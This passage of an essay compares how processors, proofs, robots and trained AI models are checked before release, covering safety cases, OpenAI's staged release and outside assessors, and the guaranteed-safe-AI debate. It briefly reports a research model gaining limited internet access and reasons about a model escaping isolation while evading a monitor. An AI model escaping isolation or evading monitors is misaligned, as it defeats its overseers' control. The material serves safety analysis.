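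SecureBio, an outside checker, found a fault, OpenAI corrected it, and SecureBio tested again, all in less than three weeks. Sign-off should work this way. But OpenAI already knew which behavior had failed, so the perfect score in the second round is weaker evidence than the same score on new kinds of requests would be. SecureBio could also have missed dangers it hadn't thought to test for.

### Safety cases and staged release

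When no list of tests is enough, engineers in other dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

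Suppose a safety case is meant to show that a model in training can't do damage over the internet. The evidence might be that the isolation fails in one run in 100 and that a monitor misses one escape in 50. If these failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one undetected escape in 5,000 runs. But a model capable enough to get past the isolation may also be capable enough to avoid the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the escapes by such models, the figure could be as high as one in 200. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson exposed the mistake of assuming that failures are independent, and a good safety case would have to include an argument that they are.

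OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages, with a review before it moves from one to the next:

| Stage | Main protection |
|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers with no live internet access |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Tests of the model's alignment and close monitoring of its behavior |
| Public release | Safeguards against misuse and misalignment at scale |

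These stages resemble OpenTitan's, except that a model can take actions during training, while an unfinished chip design is only a set of files. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. A review before public release would have come too late to prevent this, so the research stage needs its own protections.

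OpenAI's system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that sends ten commands a second could send 350 in that time, so safety has to depend mostly on isolating the model from the internet.

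Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The advisory group can object, but the leaders who decide also want to sell the model. This arrangement is not very independent by the standards of the car industry, where the highest level of independence requires a reviewer with separate management and release authority.

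In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor that can publish a disagreement has some influence even if it can't stop a release. Its influence will depend on how soon it can publish and how much OpenAI can ask it to leave out.

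### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that safety cases and tests will never be enough for very capable AI, and want proofs instead. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

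Take a warehouse robot with an AI system that plans its route. The specification says that the robot must stop at least half a meter from a person who is standing still. It drives at 2 meters per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and, according to the world model, slows down by 2 meters per second every second. It therefore needs

2 × 0.1 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.2 meters

to stop. If a simple controller always brakes when a person is 1.7 meters away, a verifier can prove that the robot meets the specification. Nobody has to understand the AI planner, because the controller overrides it.

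Then somebody spills oil, and the brakes work half as well. The robot needs 2.2 meters to stop and hits the person. The proof contains no error, but it relied on a world model that was wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so its guarantee holds in the physical world only to the extent that the model describes that world accurately. Dickson argues that the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does in a human body. A prediction also needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. And checking the proof that came with a physical machine isn't enough for a buyer, because the machine may have changed, so somebody has to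 keep inspecting it.

Defenders of the approach can reply that a model can be inexact if it errs on the safe side. If the robot's model assumes braking of only 0.8 meters per second every second, the controller has to start braking 3.2 meters away, and the proof still holds on the oil. The robot will be slower, as a chip is with a larger timing margin. Dalrymple and colleagues also claim only a guarantee relative to the world model, and every timing report on a chip has the same limitation. Chipmakers rely on these reports with mostly good results, although some Raptor Lake chips failed because an assumption about voltage was wrong.

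A stricter specification can also avoid the hard part of the modeling. The maker of a DNA machine could prove that its software accepts only sequences from an approved list, which requires no biology, instead of proving that the machine never makes anything harmful. But people still have to decide what goes on the list, and the machine will reject harmless new sequences. Somebody also has to make sure that nobody bypasses the software, so Dickson's point about inspection still holds.

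Since 2024, writing the proofs has become much less of an obstacle. AI systems that can write 73,000 lines of Lean about circuits can probably write long proofs about controllers too, but they can't prove facts about the physical world, such as that a floor is dry. Dickson seems right about general-purpose assistants, since nobody has a mathematical model of what a persuasive message does to a reader, or even a safe bound on its effect. Dalrymple and colleagues have a better case for machines with a narrow job and a few measurable limits, where engineers already know how to choose a margin.

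### The artifacts compared

The table applies the five questions to each kind of work. For trained models, failures could do the most damage, but the specification and the reference are among the weakest.

| Artifact | Specification | Reference | Check that doesn't depend on the maker | Moment of release | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | Published instruction set | Simulator such as Spike | Strong | Tape-out | High |
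| Machine-checked proof | Formal statement that people must read | Not needed | Very strong for the steps | Publication, easy to correct | Usually low, but so is the cost of checking |
| C compiler | Language standard | GCC | Strong, for the programs tested | Each new version | Varies with what people compile |
| Online shop | Bug reports and tests | The previous version, in part | Tests, which err both ways, and reviewers | Gradual and mostly reversible | Low for most changes, high for lost data |
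| Research proposal | None | Experts who often disagree | Weak | Decision to fund it | Wasted work, or a missed discovery |
| Experiment with a fixed measure | The measure | Earlier results | Good, if people chose the measure well | Report of the result | Usually wasted work |
| Warehouse robot | Written safety limits | World model with margins | Strong, if the world model holds | Installation, then inspections | High |
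| Trained model | General rules | None, except for compressed copies | Tests of particular behaviors | Several, but it can act during training | Possibly very high |
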